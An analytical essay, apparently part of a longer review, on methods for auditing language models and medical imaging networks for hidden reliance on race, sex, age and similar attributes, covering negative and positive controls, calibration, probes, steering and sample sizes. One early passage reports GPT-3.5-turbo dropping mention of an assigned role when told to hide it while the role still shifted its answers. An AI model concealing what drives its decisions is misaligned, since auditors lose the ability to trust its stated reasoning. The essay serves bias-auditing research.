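Dropping concepts that a model mentions can leave large gaps. In the university task, the search dropped about 80% of the concepts before testing any edits. Race was one of those dropped for Grok, which mentioned it as a consideration in 67.5% of its answers to the original applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's admission rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for applicants who appeared to belong to a minority. The paper says that the same bias operates in both models, but it never measured the effect in Grok. Mentioning a concept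 does not establish that it influenced the decision, and in loan decisions Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

A cue can also influence a model's decision without the model mentioning it. The model's written reasoning shows only what it discloses, so finding out what influences the decision requires changing the input. In another of the study's experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo judged political statements while playing a Republican. The role raised its rate of agreement by 19.4 points, and the model cited the role in 18% of the relevant answers. When the researchers told it to hide the role, the model stopped citing it entirely, but the rate of agreement still rose by 23.4 points.

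Models disclose some influences much more often than others. In an experiment cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, Chua and Evans planted hints such as a professor's suggested answer. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, acknowledged the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models.

Results for ordinary details in a file are more mixed. Arcuschin and colleagues examined 1,185 combinations of a concept and a model in which the edits had changed at least some decisions. In 55.5% of these, the model cited the concept in more than half of the relevant answers, and in 25.3% it did so in no more than a tenth. Many of the concepts were ordinary qualifications, which there is no obvious reason for a model to conceal. When Claude changed a loan decision after an edit to the applicant's ethnicity, it cited ethnicity 1.7% of the time,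 and the corresponding rate for religion was 12.4%. These two figures are not typical of demographic influences, because the search reports only concepts with low citation rates.

The study also questions whether reasoning models are more open about such influences. It compares QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a standard model built from the same base, and reports that in each, about 97% of the concepts with significant effects were dropped because the model had cited them. These percentages appear to be wrong, because the paper counts all 99 concepts left after step 4 for QwQ-32B as significant but elsewhere lists 25 of them as not significant. The comparison therefore does not show that the two models are equally open.

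### Cues that a computer can check

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for a narrower type of cue. It also takes suggestions from a language model, but each one has to be a pattern that a line of code can detect, such as a negative word in the second of two sentences. The code can then confirm that an edit removed the pattern. A separate model checks that the edit preserved the meaning.

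The experiments tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The search keeps patterns associated with one of these answers in two separate parts of the training data. It edits out each pattern and measures how much the model's probability for that answer falls. A statistically significant fall of more than three percentage points counts as reliance.

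BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten in the training data.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on film reviews, where it should find no shortcuts. Words of praise predict a positive review because they help make it positive, and replacing them without changing the sentiment should not change the prediction. The method correctly found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns it tested. This is a negative control for the whole procedure, though they ran it on only one model.

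In a test on detecting toxic online comments, the search found words for six of eight demographic groups without using demographic labels. It missed the words for men and women.

UNMASK needs the correct answers for its training examples and the model's probabilities, and an auditor of a hiring model may have neither. It also cannot express a style or topic as a line of code, so it might find a single feature of a dialect but not the dialect as a whole. Arcuschin and colleagues' search can use any concept that a model can describe, but it relies on other models to judge whether the edits are clean.

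Both methods need a threshold to decide whether an effect is real. UNMASK requires a fall of three points, and Arcuschin and colleagues test whether the effect differs from zero. Neither measures how much harmless edits of the same kind would change the model's output. Matched paraphrases can provide that comparison for a single edit, but a search across many concepts needs a more general comparison.

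### When harmless concepts have effects too

One of the checks by Arcuschin and colleagues shows why zero may be the wrong baseline. They took nine hiring concepts, wrote three new sets of edits for each, and ran them on the smaller Gemma model with about 1,336 files. The search's main runs had flagged four of the concepts as biases, though not necessarily in this model. The table gives each concept's average effect across the three sets.

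| Concept | Flagged as a bias? | Rise in interview rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to relocate | No | 2.8 |
| Skill with equipment | No | 2.3 |
| Black candidate | Yes | 2.2 |
| Professional email address | No | 2.0 |
| Microsoft Office skills | No | 1.8 |
| Fluent Spanish | Yes | 1.6 |
| Female candidate (two concepts) | Yes | 1.4 each |
| Higher education level | No | 1.4 |

The flagged concepts raised the interview rate by 1.6 points on average, and the unflagged ones raised it by 2.0. Some of the unflagged concepts, such as education, are qualifications that should help, so they are not valid negative controls. But a professional-looking email address helped about as much as signs that the candidate was Black. If almost any favourable-looking addition raises the rate by two points, an effect of that size is weak evidence of reliance on race.

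Epidemiologists have the same problem with large medical databases, where even a small bias can look highly significant. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) applied three study designs to drugs that are not believed to cause the outcome being studied. About 5% of these negative controls should have shown a significant effect, but 17 of 34 did in one design and 33 of 46 did in each of the other two.

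Their solution, empirical calibration, uses the negative controls to estimate how much bias to expect. Let yᵢ be the estimated effect of control i, and let sᵢ be its standard error, which measures random error. The method assumes that each control also has a bias of its own, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The estimates therefore vary around μ with variance σ² + sᵢ², and standard software can find the values of μ and σ that fit them best. For a suspect concept with effect y and standard error s, the calibrated test is

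z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

The ordinary test is the special case in which μ and σ are both zero.

In one example, Claude's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions, over 2,500 applications. The reported p-value, below one in a million, implies a standard error of about 0.75 points and a z of 4.9. The paper's 95% confidence interval is much wider, from 0.4 to 7.0 points, probably because its method ignores the pairing between the two versions of each application.

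Now suppose that an auditor also tests 50 harmless concepts on the same applications, and that their effects have a mean bias of 0.005 and a spread of 0.015. These two numbers are invented. The calibrated result is

z = (0.037 − 0.005) / √(0.015² + 0.0075²) = 0.032 / 0.0168 = 1.9

with a p-value of 0.056. An effect that seemed almost impossible to explain by chance is now only slightly larger than the auditor would expect from a harmless edit.

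More applications would shrink the standard error but not the spread of 0.015, so z could never exceed 2.1 for this effect. If the auditor were testing 100 suspect concepts and needed a z of 3.5, no effect below about 5.7 points could pass. Cleaner edits would help more because they should reduce the spread itself.

*Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, by Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues, gives a medical example of such an improvement. In a crude comparison of two painkillers, no relative risk between 0.6 and 2.1 could ever be significant after calibration. When the researchers matched similar patients, the controls showed little bias and calibration made hardly any difference.

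### Choosing comparable controls

Calibration requires the biases of the suspect concept and the controls to be exchangeable, meaning that the suspect's bias could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the controls'. The biases need not be equal, so this is a weaker version of the shared-bias condition, and Schuemie argues in *Method Validity* that it is more realistic. Because the full set of hidden causes is unknowable, using many varied controls, typically 50 to 100, is safer than looking for one perfect match.

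Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016) challenged this assumption in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*. In one of their simulations, the controls were so biased that harmless drugs appeared to triple the odds of the outcome, so calibration corrected for bias that the comparison of interest mostly lacked. Schuemie and colleagues replied that real controls vary far more than the simulated ones, and that no sensible researcher would continue after seeing such results.

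They recommend checking the controls by calibrating each one against all the others. If the method works, about 5% of the controls should appear significant. They acknowledge that passing this check shows only that the controls are exchangeable with one another, not that the suspect concept belongs among them. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* likewise concedes that nobody can know for certain whether it does. According to Bots and colleagues, calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones if this assumption fails.

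An auditor has an advantage over epidemiologists here because the auditor designs the control edits. As with paraphrases, the controls should match the suspect edit in length and position, and the same model should write all the edits. A mismatch would make the estimated spread too large or too small. If the suspect edit changes one sentence about religion, each control could change one about the applicant's favourite season or the colour of their front door. Sentence changes would be poor controls for a name swap, which may alter a file in a dozen places.

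The direction of each control also matters. If the suspect edit adds a sentence, the auditor should compute every control effect as the approval rate with an added sentence minus the rate without one, so that μ includes any general benefit of longer files. If the two versions differ only in what a sentence says, as with two religions, the order of the versions in each control is arbitrary. The auditor should then set μ to zero, because reversing some of the controls would change their average without changing anything about the model.

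The auditor should also avoid using unflagged concepts from a search as controls. They went unflagged partly because their effects were small, so they would understate the spread. Many of them are also legitimate qualifications.

### Controls that turn out to be proxy cues

A concept chosen as a harmless control may itself signal the forbidden attribute. In a loan application, for example, a preference for golf or basketball may suggest the applicant's race. If the model relies on race, this control will have a real effect, and the calibration will treat that effect as ordinary bias.

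Suppose that 50 valid controls have a mean bias of 0.5 points and a spread of 1 point. The 3.7-point effect, with its standard error of 0.75, then has a calibrated z of 2.6. Now suppose instead that ten of the 50 are proxy cues whose effects average 4 points, with the same spread. The mean for all 50 rises to 1.2 points and the spread to 1.7, so z falls to 1.3. Because the proxy cues' effects reflect the model's reliance on the attribute, including them among the controls makes the suspect effect look normal.

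To calibrate when some controls may be invalid, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, fit two normal distributions to the controls instead of one and treat the larger group as valid. In simulations with 100 to 300 controls, of which 70% to 90% were valid, this method kept false alarms near 5% in most settings, while the single-distribution method often failed to. It assumes that more than half of the controls are valid. If a model responds to many small signs of race or class, most of an auditor's controls could be proxy cues, and the method would use the wrong group as the baseline. It could also discard harmless edits with large effects, which would make the estimated spread too small.

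Screening the controls before looking at the audited model's decisions is safer. The auditor can train a classifier to predict the forbidden attribute from the files, then reject any control edit that noticeably changes the classifier's predictions. A control that passes may still carry a signal that the classifier missed. But rejecting controls because they changed the audited model's decisions would be worse, since it would remove the variation that the auditor must measure to calibrate the threshold.

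## Testing with the model's internals or by retraining

An auditor who has a model's weights or can retrain it can check whether the model encodes the forbidden attribute, then change how strongly it does. Finding the attribute is much easier than changing how strongly it is encoded, and medical imaging researchers have disagreed about how much can be concluded from finding it.

### Race in chest X-rays

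In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three large collections of chest X-rays to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists cannot tell from the images. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.99, and they stayed at 0.89 or higher when the researchers tested the networks on another collection. The researchers could not identify the source of the signal. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of at most 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses did so with at most 0.61. Blanking out any ninth of the image made little difference, and the networks could still predict race from images filtered until nothing in them was recognizable as an X-ray.

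The researchers had trained these networks to detect race, so the results show only that the images contain information about race. A hospital would use a network trained to detect disease. Its earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer weighs the features to produce a diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues kept the earlier layers of a disease network fixed and trained a new final layer to predict race from the features. The AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They concluded that such networks are likely to learn cues to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

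Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, objected that the test discards the layer that makes the decision. Suppose a network computes two features and bases its diagnosis on their sum. If the difference between the features varies with race but the sum does not, a new final layer can recover race by subtracting one feature from the other, even though race does not affect the diagnosis.

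They then ran the same test on several networks, including two that had never been trained on medical images. The table gives the AUROCs for race on one of their two datasets.

| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network trained on white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
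| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs is a negative control for the test. It was never trained to diagnose disease, yet its features predicted race as well as the disease networks' features did. Banerjee and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence that their disease network had learned to recognize race, and even weaker evidence that it used race. Glocker and colleagues compare the test to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, meaning that failing to find race would rule out reliance on it, but finding race is little evidence of reliance.

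The control doesn't rule out that the disease networks rely on race either, so Glocker and colleagues tested for this in other ways. They trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. If race were useful for diagnosis, the added labels might have improved disease prediction, but the AUROCs for disease hardly changed. This is weak evidence against reliance, because a network can use race in place of medical signs without becoming more accurate. They also reduced the combined network's 1,024 features to the few directions along which patients differed most. The first direction mainly separated patients by sex, the second by disease, and the third and fourth by race. The method always produces perpendicular directions, so their being perpendicular isn't evidence that the network separates race from disease, but the two could have shared a direction and mostly did not.

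Glocker and colleagues set the threshold so that the network wrongly reported "no finding" for 20% of the patients who did have a finding. In one dataset, the rate for Black patients was three percentage points higher. The gap disappeared when the researchers resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, but the network was still worse at detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

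### Retraining with more or less of the attribute

A more direct approach is to change how strongly a network encodes the attribute and see whether its errors change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sound basis for it. *SHORTKIT-ML* mentions networks that recognize a collapsed lung by the chest drain, which doctors insert after finding the problem.

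Age is a difficult attribute to test because it can be a shortcut and a real risk factor for the same disease. Brown and colleagues therefore count its influence as a shortcut only if it makes the network less fair without considerably improving its performance. Their test has five steps:

1. Add a second final layer that predicts the attribute from the same features as the diagnosis.
2. Train many versions of the network. In some, training rewards features that help predict the attribute, and in others it penalizes them.
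3. Freeze each version's features and measure how well a new layer can predict the attribute from them.
4. Measure each version's unfairness. For age, this is how steeply the error rates rise or fall as patients get older.
5. Check whether the versions that encode the attribute more strongly are also less fair.

The researchers used 25 strengths of reward or penalty and trained five networks at each, for a total of 125 per test. To check the method, they also built a shortcut based on age into the data. In the original data, patients with an effusion were about three years older on average than those without. The researchers widened this difference to 11 years by dropping some older patients without an effusion and some younger patients with one. In another copy of the data, they removed the age difference.

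The table gives the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness, which would be 1 if every increase in encoding came with an increase in unfairness. The signs for age are reversed from the paper's because the paper measured encoding by the error in predicting age.

| Diagnosis and attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Age difference widened | 0.668 | Below 0.001 |
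| Effusion, age | Original | 0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | Age difference removed | −0.116 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), race | Original | 0.469 | Below 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.177 | 0.075 |

The first row is a positive control and the third a negative one, and the method passed both. The two datasets also show that the amount of age information a model encodes reveals little about how much it relies on age. Among versions that could predict age to within about nine years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life in those trained on the balanced data and 47% in those trained on data with the planted shortcut.

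In the cardiomegaly test, networks that encoded race more strongly treated Black and white patients less equally. Some versions were fairer than the original network and just as accurate, so whatever made the original unfair was not necessary for its accuracy.

Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of unfairness in the acne network, but the result is better described as uncertain. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the network encoded age strongly and often missed acne in older patients. A shortcut could explain these misses, but so could other causes, such as acne looking different at different ages. The correlation of 0.177 is close to the 0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data. The p-values also depend on how many versions the researchers trained, so a small correlation would become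 significant if they trained enough.

Retraining a network to encode age less also weakens features that indicate both age and disease, much as deleting "forklift" from a résumé removes a qualification. In the original effusion data, the versions that encoded age less were slightly fairer but also less accurate. Lower accuracy can make a network look fairer, because a network with random outputs would make errors equally often at every age. Brown and colleagues excluded versions with an AUROC below 0.8, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

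An auditor could check for such side effects by running the same procedure on an irrelevant feature that the network encodes about as strongly, such as image brightness. If suppressing brightness reduced the age disparity as much as suppressing age did, the general disturbance from retraining would explain the result. The balanced dataset is a partial check, because the same retraining had no consistent effect on fairness there.

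The method also tests a way of training rather than the particular network a hospital has installed. Brown and colleagues say it does not measure the size of a shortcut's effect. Because it compares only error rates, it could miss reliance that leaves those rates equal. Training 125 versions is practical for a small résumé screener but not for a large language model, which an employer usually can't retrain at all.

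### Beer, beans and knees

A control outcome can test the data, the network and the training method together. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, replaced the usual medical labels with ones that a knee X-ray should not reveal: whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. A standard image network trained to predict these labels from knee X-rays reached AUROCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

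The researchers traced these scores to several confounders in the images. Networks could also predict the patient's sex and race, the clinic and the equipment's manufacturer from the same collection of more than 25,000 X-rays, according to ZME Science. They could even predict the year of the X-ray. If patients at one clinic drink less beer and its machine leaves a recognizable trace in the image, a network can predict beer drinking from the trace. Removing the confounders barely helped, because when the researchers stopped a network from learning one, it learned another that it had not used before, as Hill explained in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Amazon's engineers had feared that their hiring tool would find substitutes in the same way after they neutralized certain terms.

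Beans are probably the better control. Heavy beer drinking can contribute to weight gain and gout, both of which affect knees, so beer is less certain to meet the no-effect condition.

The knee study raises a doubt about the race results, because a network might infer race from a hospital's equipment. If so, its accuracy should drop at other hospitals, but in Banerjee and colleagues' tests, the networks could mostly still predict race there. The researchers also point out that in two of their three chest X-ray collections, patients of every race were X-rayed in the same places using the same procedures.

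An auditor can use a similar control when a classifier seems to find a forbidden attribute in job applications. Suppose several offices scanned the applications, each with its own software, and a classifier predicts religion with an AUROC of 0.70. The auditor could train the same classifier to predict whether applicants prefer cats to dogs. If it scores nearly as well, it may be using differences between the offices' scans in both cases. This control meets the shared-bias condition only if the preference varies between offices.

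Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's result, are not a reliable safeguard. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the bean predictions came with spurious saliency maps.

### When a probe finds nothing

Language models also turn their inputs into lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the model revises. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict something about the text, such as the sex of the person it describes. It does the same job as the new final layer in the X-ray test, so its success shows only that the activations encode this information, not that the model relies on it.

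A probe might succeed by memorizing its training examples. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to check for this. They assigned random labels to words and trained the same kind of probe to predict them. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its success reflects its ability to memorize more than what the model has encoded.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, address the opposite problem, where a probe doesn't detect the feature. A model must encode a feature to rely on it, but their theory shows when it would be a mistake to rule out reliance because a probe found nothing.

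Researchers tested probes for gender, race, religion and age on six models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. In the first test, every sentence mentioned the attribute. For example, some pairs of sentences differed only in using "man" or "woman". The probes had an AUROC of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. In the second test, only 30% of the 300 sentences mentioned the attribute, and the rest had random labels. The AUROCs for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

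The fall is mostly arithmetic. Let p be the share of texts that mention the attribute, and suppose the probe recognizes every mention. To calculate the AUROC, draw one text at random from each group. If at least one of them mentions the attribute, the probe ranks the pair correctly. If neither does, which happens with probability (1 − p)², the probe is right half the time. Therefore

AUROC = 1 − (1 − p)²/2

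When p is 0.3, this gives a limit of 0.755. The trained probes scored a little lower because they had few training examples. A more complex probe cannot beat this limit, and with 300 texts, the nonlinear probes that Hai and Li tried usually did worse than the linear ones.

Suppose that 5% of résumés mention something that reveals the applicant's religion, and that a model encodes every mention perfectly. The best possible AUROC is then 0.549. With 300 résumés, half from each group, chance alone typically moves the AUROC by about 0.033 in either direction, so an auditor would probably find nothing significant. Hai and Li calculate that with this sample size, 5% or 6% of résumés must reveal the attribute before even an ideal probe has a 50% chance of detecting it. In their simulations, trained probes needed two to two and a half times that share. Below that level, they argue, the auditor should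 report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

They also ran a negative control on their own procedure by replacing the activations with random noise. The standard significance test gave false alarms in 7% to 11% of cases instead of the expected 5%, because the probes that scored different parts of the data had overlapping training examples. Treating five reshuffles of the same data as independent tests increased the rate to between 22% and 37%. They corrected for this by multiplying the standard error by 1.4.

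The formula assumes that texts without an explicit mention carry no information about the attribute, which is often false. Hai and Li trained probes on words like "man" and "woman", then applied them to sentences that mentioned only a profession. The probes separated mostly male from mostly female occupations with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.87. A résumé is full of such indirect information, so counting only explicit mentions would understate the signal in it.

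### Steering

To test for reliance, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the decision changes. One way is steering, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction while the model runs. The direction for sex, for example, might run from the average activation for texts about men to the average for texts about women.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, built an audit around this technique. They delete explicit mentions of the attribute from the file or make them neutral. At one layer of the model, they then replace each activation with

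h₀ + λv

where h₀ is the original activation with its existing component in the direction of the attribute removed, v is the steering vector and λ sets the strength of the push. For gender, a λ of −1 is strongly masculine and 1 is strongly feminine. They run each file at 11 values of λ and fit a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the model's sensitivity to the attribute.

They compared steering with input edits in small models (seven or eight billion parameters) on four simulated tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical exam questions. In credit scoring, changing the stated gender from male to female lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average predicted probability of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points. The slope for steering was −5.1 points, also in women's favour. In admissions and medicine, both methods mostly found little bias.

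The trial results are harder to interpret. The model had to convict or acquit a defendant on the basis of one unrelated remark. The table shows the effect on conviction rates in percentage points, with positive numbers meaning more convictions for Black defendants. The steering columns give the change for each unit of λ, so you can't directly compare the size of these effects with those of the edits.

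| Model | Remark in African American English | Stated race | Steering, vector from dialect | Steering, vector from texts about identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B, a legal model | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasize that steering showed dependence on race where the dialect test showed little. But stating the defendant's race had a large effect in every model, in the opposite direction from steering. They regard the disagreement between the dialect test and the stated-race test as a sign that input tests are unreliable. It could also mean that the models respond differently to different signals of race, as Hofmann and colleagues found with dialect. In that case, no single direction represents race, and the steering result can't be used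 to predict how the models will treat a defendant whose file states their race.

The evidence for the gender result is better. Cyberey and colleagues added first names to the credit files without stating anyone's gender. In all four models, feminine names lowered the predicted risk, in agreement with steering. One of the models, a financial version of Llama, had appeared to favour men when the researchers changed only the stated gender. With names used by only one sex, Llama-3.1-8B's gap was 4.3 points, close to the steering slope, but it fell to 1.3 points when they included names that were at least 90% male or female, a group that would cover most ordinary names. The steering slope may therefore exaggerate the effect of the names that a bank would see.

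### The control that steering needs

A model may change its decision after any sufficiently large push to its activations, just as it may change an answer after a harmless paraphrase. The auditor therefore needs to compare pushes along the attribute's direction with equally large pushes in unrelated directions. Cyberey and colleagues report no such control, though they ran other checks.

They repeated the audit with steering vectors from a second dataset and got broadly similar results. For gender, though, the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.97, where 1 means identical), so similar results were almost guaranteed. They also checked whether steering changed the influence of legitimate factors such as credit history, and found that it hardly did, while adding names changed it somewhat more. This suggests that steering did little damage to the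 rest of the decision, but steering in an irrelevant direction could also raise or lower every applicant's score without changing the influence of credit history.

Finally, they cite the low sensitivities in admissions and medicine as evidence that steering does not find bias everywhere. This is closer to a negative control, but nobody knows whether the models are unbiased on those tasks. The same amount of steering could also have less effect there simply because the models are more certain of their answers.

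Random directions are the easiest control to produce, but they may be too weak. Each of Llama-3.1-8B's activations contains 4,096 numbers, so a random push typically has only about a sixty-fourth of its length along any particular direction that matters to the decision. Almost any meaningful concept would have more effect. A stricter control uses vectors for irrelevant concepts, such as summer and winter or cats and dogs, which the auditor extracts in the same way as the forbidden feature's vector and scales to the same length.

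The auditor can then calibrate the result as with control edits. Suppose the slopes for 50 irrelevant concepts average zero, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The gender slope of −5.1 would be only about two standard deviations from zero, which is weak evidence if the auditor is testing several attributes. If the standard deviation were 0.5 points, the same slope would be about ten standard deviations from zero, and general sensitivity to steering could not explain it.

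Cyberey and colleagues extracted the race vector from texts in African American English, including tweets, and versions of the same texts in mainstream English. The vector may therefore combine race with slang, informality and unusual spelling, so it needs a further control. An auditor could extract another vector from informal and formal versions of texts by white writers. If steering along that vector raised convictions just as much, the models might be responding to informality instead of race.

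## Judging what a positive or null result shows

A null result from a negative control does not prove that a comparison is unbiased. As with the exam in the hiring log, biases can cancel out, the control may share only some of the hidden causes, or its estimate may be too imprecise to reveal an association. Bots and colleagues also warn that negative controls can be poor at detecting errors that push an estimate toward zero, such as mistakes in recording who belongs to which group. A positive control may work better for those errors.

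The main comparison has a similar weakness. If swapping names changes nothing, either the model ignores names or the test was too weak to detect their effect. To tell these apart, the auditor needs a positive control and a calculation of how many cases the test requires.

### Positive controls

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested whether writing style affects how models resolve complaints about US financial firms. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini were each told to rewrite every complaint in 36 styles that suggested different ages, places, levels of education and social classes, while preserving the facts. Each model then decided whether the customers in its own set of rewrites should get money, some other remedy or nothing, and a third system, Jev, judged both sets. In the final test on 1,000 complaints, the rate of monetary remedies never differed between groups by more than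 half a percentage point.

Gaps this small could mean the systems barely respond to anything in a complaint. To check, Priest changed the facts in 200 complaints. One version added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini's rate of monetary remedies differed by 91.5 percentage points between these versions. Across the three systems, the response to facts was 49 to 387 times as large as the largest response to style.

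This rules out general insensitivity, but a 91-point effect is easy to detect, so finding one is little evidence that the test could detect a one-point effect. The check on gendered wording in *Compared to What?* has the same limitation. The ratio of 387 is also a poor measure of sensitivity, because it grows as the style effect shrinks, whatever the sample size.

Another part of Priest's study shows how much an easy positive control can miss. Two more language models checked whether the rewrites had changed any facts that could affect the remedy. Both flagged at least 98% of the deliberate changes. But on the ordinary rewrites, one flagged 3.3% and the other 11.7%, and they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

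A positive control is more informative when its effect is about as large as the one the auditor is looking for. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models fictitious job applications, loan applications and emergency cases that differed in the person's name. In one format, the models ranked four files at a time. The researchers planted disparities of four sizes in the emergency rankings and ran their usual analysis.

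| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the smaller ones from zero. The study on charitable aid that prompted this audit reported a ranking effect of only 0.067 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their positive controls do not work reliably at the effect sizes in dispute.

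An auditor who has decision records can plant an effect in them. Bots and colleagues describe how epidemiologists do this by raising the frequency of a control outcome by a known amount. A hiring auditor could change enough of the women's exam passes to fails to lower their pass rate by three points, then check that the analysis finds a gap three points larger. This tests the analysis but not the quality of the records. If 10% of the entries for sex are wrong in two groups of equal size, the analysis will measure a real ten-point gap as eight points, but it will measure a gap planted according to the recorded sex at full size.

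### How many cases a test needs

For paired yes-or-no decisions, the calculation follows from McNemar's test. Let n be the number of pairs, f the share in which the two decisions differ, and e the net shift, which is the share that changes in one direction minus the share that changes in the other. The test statistic is then about

z = e√(n/f)

with a random error of about 1 either way. The usual threshold is 1.96. To pass it 80% of the time, z has to average 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8, so

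n = 2.8² × f/e² = 7.84 × f/e²

If 12% of decisions change and the auditor wants to detect a three-point shift, n is 7.84 × 0.12/0.03², or about 1,050 pairs. The table gives the number of pairs for other rates of change and for a search that tests 100 concepts and therefore needs a z of 3.5.

| Decisions that change | Pairs for a single test | Pairs for each of 100 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 350 | 840 |
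| 6% | 520 | 1,260 |
| 12% | 1,050 | 2,510 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 4,190 |

The rates in the table are realistic. In Priest's study, two styles of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, and three of Young and Matthews's five models changed about 12% of their urgency ratings when the patient's sex changed. Smaller effects require many more pairs. If 12% of pairs change, detecting a net shift of one percentage point takes about 9,400 pairs.

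A control edit adds to the number. The directional comparison subtracts the control shift from the targeted shift, and the original decision cancels out:

[D(x′) − D(x)] − [D(x″) − D(x)] = D(x′) − D(x″)

The auditor is therefore comparing the two edited files with each other. If each edit independently changed 12% of decisions, the two files would get different decisions 21% of the time (2 × 0.12 × 0.88), and the test would need about 1,840 pairs. The true rate of disagreement, which a pilot run can measure, is probably lower because both edits tend to change the same borderline cases.

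Without pairing, as in most decision records, detecting a three-point difference between rates near 50% takes about 4,400 people in each group.

These numbers assume independent cases. Vohra and Ravikiran combined 12 files with 40 names in each field, which gives 480 versions but only 12 sets of qualifications. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* used 24,024 pairs for each model in its test of race. If all the pairs were independent, they would be enough to detect a shift of about 0.6 points at a 12% rate of change, but they came from only 6,007 job postings. An auditor should account for this dependence in the analysis and add new files before adding more names.

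Ruling out a shift of a given size takes more cases than detecting one. To rule out a three-point shift in either direction, an auditor needs the whole 95% interval to lie between −3 and 3 points. If the true shift is zero and 12% of decisions change, about 1,400 pairs give an 80% chance of this result.

Vohra and Ravikiran tried to rule out the published ranking effect of 0.067 positions. Their first 150 groups of job applications were not enough, so they added 600 more and could then rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions. They disclose that they decided to add the extra groups after seeing the first result. For loans and emergency cases, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so an effect of the published size may still exist there.

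None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests, but this does not show that every effect is zero. When the models rated job applications separately, Black names raised the score by 0.047 points out of 5, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.092, so a small advantage for Black names is quite plausible.

### CleanScore and leaked test questions

*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) makes the most complete use of negative controls in an audit of language models, but it has a different target. It tests whether models do better on published test questions because they saw those questions in training. For each question, Opoku and Banahene used a language model to write two new versions with the same numbers, facts and answer. They then compared a model's accuracy on the public version with its average accuracy on the new ones.

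A gap could mean that the model remembers the public wording or that the new versions are harder. To measure the effect of rewriting alone, the researchers made a private control bank of 60 maths problems and 40 science questions, each with an original and two rewrites. None had ever been public, so no model could have remembered them.

The bank satisfies the no-effect condition, but the shared-bias condition is less certain, because rewriting may affect public and private questions differently. CleanScore allows for this with a "transport radius", ρ. Let τ be the effect of having seen the questions, m the effect of rewriting on the public questions, and m₀ its effect on the private ones. Then

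- the gap on public questions is τ + m;
- the gap on private questions is m₀;
- the difference between m and m₀ is at most ρ.

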